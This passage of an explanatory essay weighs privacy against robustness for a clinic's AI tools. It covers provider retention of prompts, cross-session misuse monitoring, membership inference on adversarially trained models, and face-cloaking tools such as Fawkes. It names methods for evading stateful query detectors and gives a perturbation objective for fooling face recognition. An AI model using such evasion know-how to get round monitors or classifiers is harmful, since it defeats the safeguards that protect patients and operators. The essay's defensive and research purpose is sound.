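| Google Cloud, ordinary Google models | Prompts that its classifiers find suspicious | Up to 90 days | Google |

CNIL's year applies to log entries such as "the assistant opened record 4711 at 15:02", while the providers' periods apply to the emails themselves, so a month is not necessarily stricter. If the clinic sends 10,000 emails a day to a provider that keeps them for 30 days, the provider holds 300,000 of them at any time. At 55 days it holds 550,000. If the provider keeps them to enforce its own rules, it may also be acting as a controller, in which case it needs its own legal basis.

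A safer model sometimes comes with longer data retention. Fable 5.1 resisted injections better than Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, but it is subject to the 30-day retention rule and Opus 5 is not. A clinic with a zero-retention agreement would have had to choose between better resistance to injection and keeping its letters off the provider's servers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary exception that lets eligible customers use the Fable models without retention in their own internal applications.

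### Remembering less

Some protections need very little data; a request limit, for example, needs only a counter. In *AI System Security*, an article from CNIL's research lab, Vallet (2022) recommends limiting requests per user, checking that the user is human, and requiring the sender to do some computation for each request. Vallet also suggests showing "low", "medium" or "high" instead of an exact confidence score, which makes each query less useful to an attacker.

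A short memory can also slow an attack considerably. Suppose the classifier allows each account 20 nearly identical uploads in any period of W days, and an attacker needs 1,000. The attack then takes about

(1,000 / 20) × W days,

which is 350 days if the clinic remembers uploads for a week and 1,500 days if it remembers them for a month. But an attacker with 50 accounts could finish within a single week, so the clinic would need to compare uploads across accounts.

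It can do this without keeping the photos. *Blacklight* (2022), a system from the University of Chicago, turns each image into a set of fingerprints and looks for matches with earlier ones, whichever account sent them. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng and colleagues, 2023) shows that attackers can beat such defences by adapting known attacks to avoid detection. In many tests, the adapted attacks succeeded almost every time. The fingerprints also remain personal data as long as the clinic can link them to a patient.

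Google describes a similar technique for its frontier models, in which it breaks text into "anonymized shingles", or short overlapping fragments, to analyse patterns of use. Whether a fragment of a patient's letter is anonymous depends on its length and content.

Providers are also moving the stored content to their customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that scanning each exchange and immediately discarding it is not enough, because sophisticated misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts. Under Anthropic's new system, the customer can keep the data in its own cloud account with its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software checks for patterns and sends warnings to the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a comparable system, in which OpenAI learns the type of suspected misuse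 but its staff cannot read the content, except for images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review.

"Zero retention" in these offers means that the provider's staff have no readable copy. The Stack points out that Anthropic's system still requires customers to store data for monitoring, so the clinic would still have to justify how long it kept the letters. But the clinic already has them in its mailbox, so this seems a real improvement on giving another company a month's worth of them. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, lists problems that such designs still face, including software updates, appeals and incident response.

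The clinic could reasonably keep fingerprints of uploads for a few weeks and a log of the assistant's actions for up to a year. The intrusion at 23andMe lasted about five months, so a 30-day log would not have preserved the start of the attack. To reconstruct a hijacking, the clinic also needs to know what the assistant had read. The log could store a reference to the email rather than another copy, along with a checksum that would reveal any later change. If staff delete the email, though, the clinic loses that evidence.

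### Hardened models and their training photos

Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked images with the correct labels, can make membership inference easier. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Song, Shokri and Mittal tested six defences on three image datasets. Three trained the model on simulated attacks, and the other three used mathematical bounds on the worst possible attack.

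The researchers gave an attacker an image that was equally likely to be from the training set or the test set. In the simplest attack, the attacker guessed "training set" if the model's confidence in the correct label exceeded a threshold. In the second, the attacker perturbed the image to make the model err, then applied a threshold to the confidence that remained. The table compares an ordinary model with one trained on projected gradient descent attacks, using the better of the two methods for each. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

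| Images | Correct guesses, ordinary model | Correct guesses, hardened model | Accuracy on normal test images, ordinary and hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of 38 people (Yale Face) | 55.9% | 68.8% | 98.3% and 96.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 57.1% | 64.5% | 92.2% and 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 75.7% | 95.0% and 87.3% |

Song and colleagues also measured the attacker's advantage, which is twice the amount by which correct guesses exceed 50%. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 14.9% to 51.3%, a factor of about 3.5. The largest increase across all six defences was a factor of 4.5, on the face images. The effect varied a lot. Another form of adversarial training raised correct guesses on the clothing images only from 57.1% to 58.8%.

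Adversarial training pushes the model to give the same answer throughout a small region around each training photo, so each of those photos influences the model more than it would in ordinary training. The hardened CIFAR-10 model classified 96% of attacked training images correctly but only 47% of attacked test images. If an attacker slightly alters a photo and the model stays confident, the attacker has good reason to suspect that the photo was in the training data.

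Hiding the confidence score protects only partially. Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) that an attacker can instead measure how much a photo can be perturbed before its label changes. Hardening increases the stability around training photos that this attack measures.

These figures do not measure how much a positive result would reveal about a patient. Song and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best, which a real attacker would have to estimate, and reported average accuracy. An advantage of 51.3% means only that the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by 51.3 percentage points. Suppose 1% of the candidates were in the training data. If the attack found 51.3% of them with no false alarms, everyone it flagged would be a member. If it found all of them but also wrongly flagged 48.7% of the others, a flagged person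 would have only a 2% chance of being a member. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) criticised earlier research for relying on such averages and proposed a risk score for each record.

The face experiment is also limited because all 38 people appeared in both the training and test images. The attack therefore revealed which photos the model had trained on, but not which people.

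### What later studies found

Later research confirmed the leak but also found conditions in which it disappears. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between Membership Privacy & Adversarially Robust Learning*, identified settings where the ordinary model overfits more than the hardened one, depending partly on the amount of training data. If overfitting causes most of the leak, today's best hardened models may leak less than 2019's. The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images is now 75.3%, up from 47% in the earlier experiment.

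The evidence on model inversion is also mixed. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* cites work from 2019 in which hardening made previously unworkable inversion attacks succeed at low resolution. A hardened model relies less on faint patterns and more on features that people can see, so adjusting an image to raise the model's confidence is more likely to produce something recognisable. This agrees with the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues that models are vulnerable to evasion because they rely on faint patterns.

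But *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) notes that adversarially trained models leak far less through inversion than their extreme robustness would predict. The paper argues that the trade-off extends further when attacks adapt to the model. Some apparent exceptions may therefore have been tested only against weak attacks, as happened with many published defences against evasion. The safest reading is that hardening often increases leakage, and that developers have to measure the increase for each model.

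### Robustness and differential privacy together

Differential privacy limits how much any single training record can affect a model, so it should counteract the leak. It is compatible with robustness in principle, because robustness concerns small changes to an input, while differential privacy concerns changes to the training data. Lécuyer and colleagues (2019) used the mathematics of differential privacy to certify robustness by treating pixels as if they were records.

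Adversarial training is hard to combine with differential privacy because the model can lose too much accuracy to be useful, in a clinic for example. *DeMem* (2024) reports that adding differential privacy to adversarial training cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 50.87% to 20.35%.

Privacy training can also make a model less robust when the developer does nothing to harden it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* cites two 2021 studies in which differentially private training made models vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and a 2023 analysis which found that such models can also be robust. The result seems to depend on the training settings, so a developer can't assume that a model with one property will have the other.

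*DeMem* proposes protecting only the training samples at highest risk, and reports that this greatly reduces leakage while preserving robustness. The approach fits the finding by Knolle and colleagues that a few patients bear most of the risk. However, it lacks the formal guarantee of differential privacy, and the set of patients at risk may change. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini and colleagues, 2022) found that when developers remove the most exposed records from training, other records become exposed. Protecting records without removing them might cause less of this shift.

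The clinic's classifier is probably better left unhardened unless tests show that hardening doesn't expose patients. A dermatologist who looks at the original photo already limits the harm from an invisible perturbation, but can't prevent the model from revealing who was in its training data. The case for hardening is stronger when a system acts without human review.

### Altered photos and patterned shirts

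A person who doesn't want a company to recognise her face may use the same methods as an attacker. Shan and colleagues (2020) built Fawkes, a program that makes small changes, called cloaks, to photos before their owner posts them. Let F(x) be the vector that a face recognition model computes for photo x, and let t be a photo of somebody else. Fawkes looks for a perturbation d that minimises

the distance between F(x + d) and F(t), with size(d) ≤ e.

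People still see the same face in a cloaked photo, but the model places it near another person's. If a company collects a woman's cloaked photos and files them under her name, its reference for her is wrong, and a normal photo of her taken in the street should not match it.

In the researchers' tests, Fawkes prevented recognition more than 95% of the time, or more than 80% when the company also had some unaltered photos. It succeeded every time against services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Megvii. Cherepanova and colleagues (2021) reported that a similar tool, LowKey, reduced the accuracy of the Amazon and Microsoft services to below 1%.

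The patterned glasses of Sharif and colleagues interfered with face recognition, but clothing can interfere earlier, when software looks for people in a video. In *Adversarial T-shirt!*, Xu and colleagues (2020) printed a computed pattern on a shirt, allowing for how the fabric creases as the wearer moves. The shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2, a widely used detector from 2016, in 57% of cases in real scenes.

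Someone can buy a new shirt when cameras improve, but can't change a cloaked photo that a company has already copied. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit et al., 2021) showed that a company can defeat cloaking by waiting for better models and running them on its old photos. A company that can use the cloaking tool itself can also train a model to resist it or detect the cloaked photos. By 2021, people had downloaded the cloaking tool Fawkes more than 500,000 times. In January of that year, the Fawkes team found that a change to Microsoft's service had weakened the protection. The team released a new version in April, but it couldn't strengthen the protection on photos already online.

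### Whether hiding is legitimate

Whether an input is adversarial depends on the operator's or user's interests, even if those interests are unlawful. A shirt designed to fool an illegal surveillance camera is therefore an adversarial input. A cloaked photo is one too if a company feeds it to a finished recognition model, but it is a form of poisoning if the company trains a model on it. Calling something an adversarial input or poisoning does not establish whether the person responsible did anything wrong.

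The argument that such evasion is legitimate self-protection runs as follows:

1. People have a right to control over how others use their faces, which data-protection law recognises by restricting the use of biometric data to identify them.
2. Some companies collect and analyse faces without a legal basis, and the people concerned usually don't know about it.
3. Complaints and fines often come too late or have no effect.
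4. Altering one's own photo or clothes is a mild way to resist, and normally harms nobody.
5. Therefore, people may do it.

Good evidence supports the second and third steps. In September 2024 the Dutch data-protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI 30.5 million euros over a database of more than 30 billion photos, many of them taken from the internet. Clearview called the decision unenforceable. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping, but a ban does not remove copies that a foreign company already holds.

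Security officials can object that a tool that hides a protester also hides a man the police have good reason to look for, since the designer can't control who wears the shirt. Fraud investigators have a related worry, because the method that moves one face away from its owner's vector can move another towards a victim's. The fourth step also isn't always true, since a cloak that places a woman's photos near a stranger's face could cause a system to give the stranger her name.

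These objections are strongest where the operator has a lawful reason to identify someone and the person gains something by deceiving the operator. They justify treating a blended passport photo as fraud. They are much weaker against someone who cloaks her holiday pictures, because a scraper has no right to an accurate database of faces.

The type of system also matters. If a patient wears the patterned glasses at the clinic's login and the face check fails to recognise him, the system refuses him entry and he harms only himself. An attacker would have to impersonate somebody to get in. A watch list, however, lets through anyone it fails to recognise, so hiding from it can defeat a legitimate security measure.

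*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert et al., 2020) argues that defences against these attacks also have political effects, because they can remove a means of resisting surveillance. The results of Radiya-Dixit and colleagues provide an example. Training a face recognition model to resist perturbations could help a bank stop impostors, but it could also help a scraper identify people who had cloaked their photos.

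The self-protection argument therefore seems right for unlawful collection, wrong for most identity checks, and hardest to judge for lawful police surveillance. In practice, the protection may not last. Someone who trusts a cloak may post photos she would otherwise have kept private, and a later model may recognise her in all of them.
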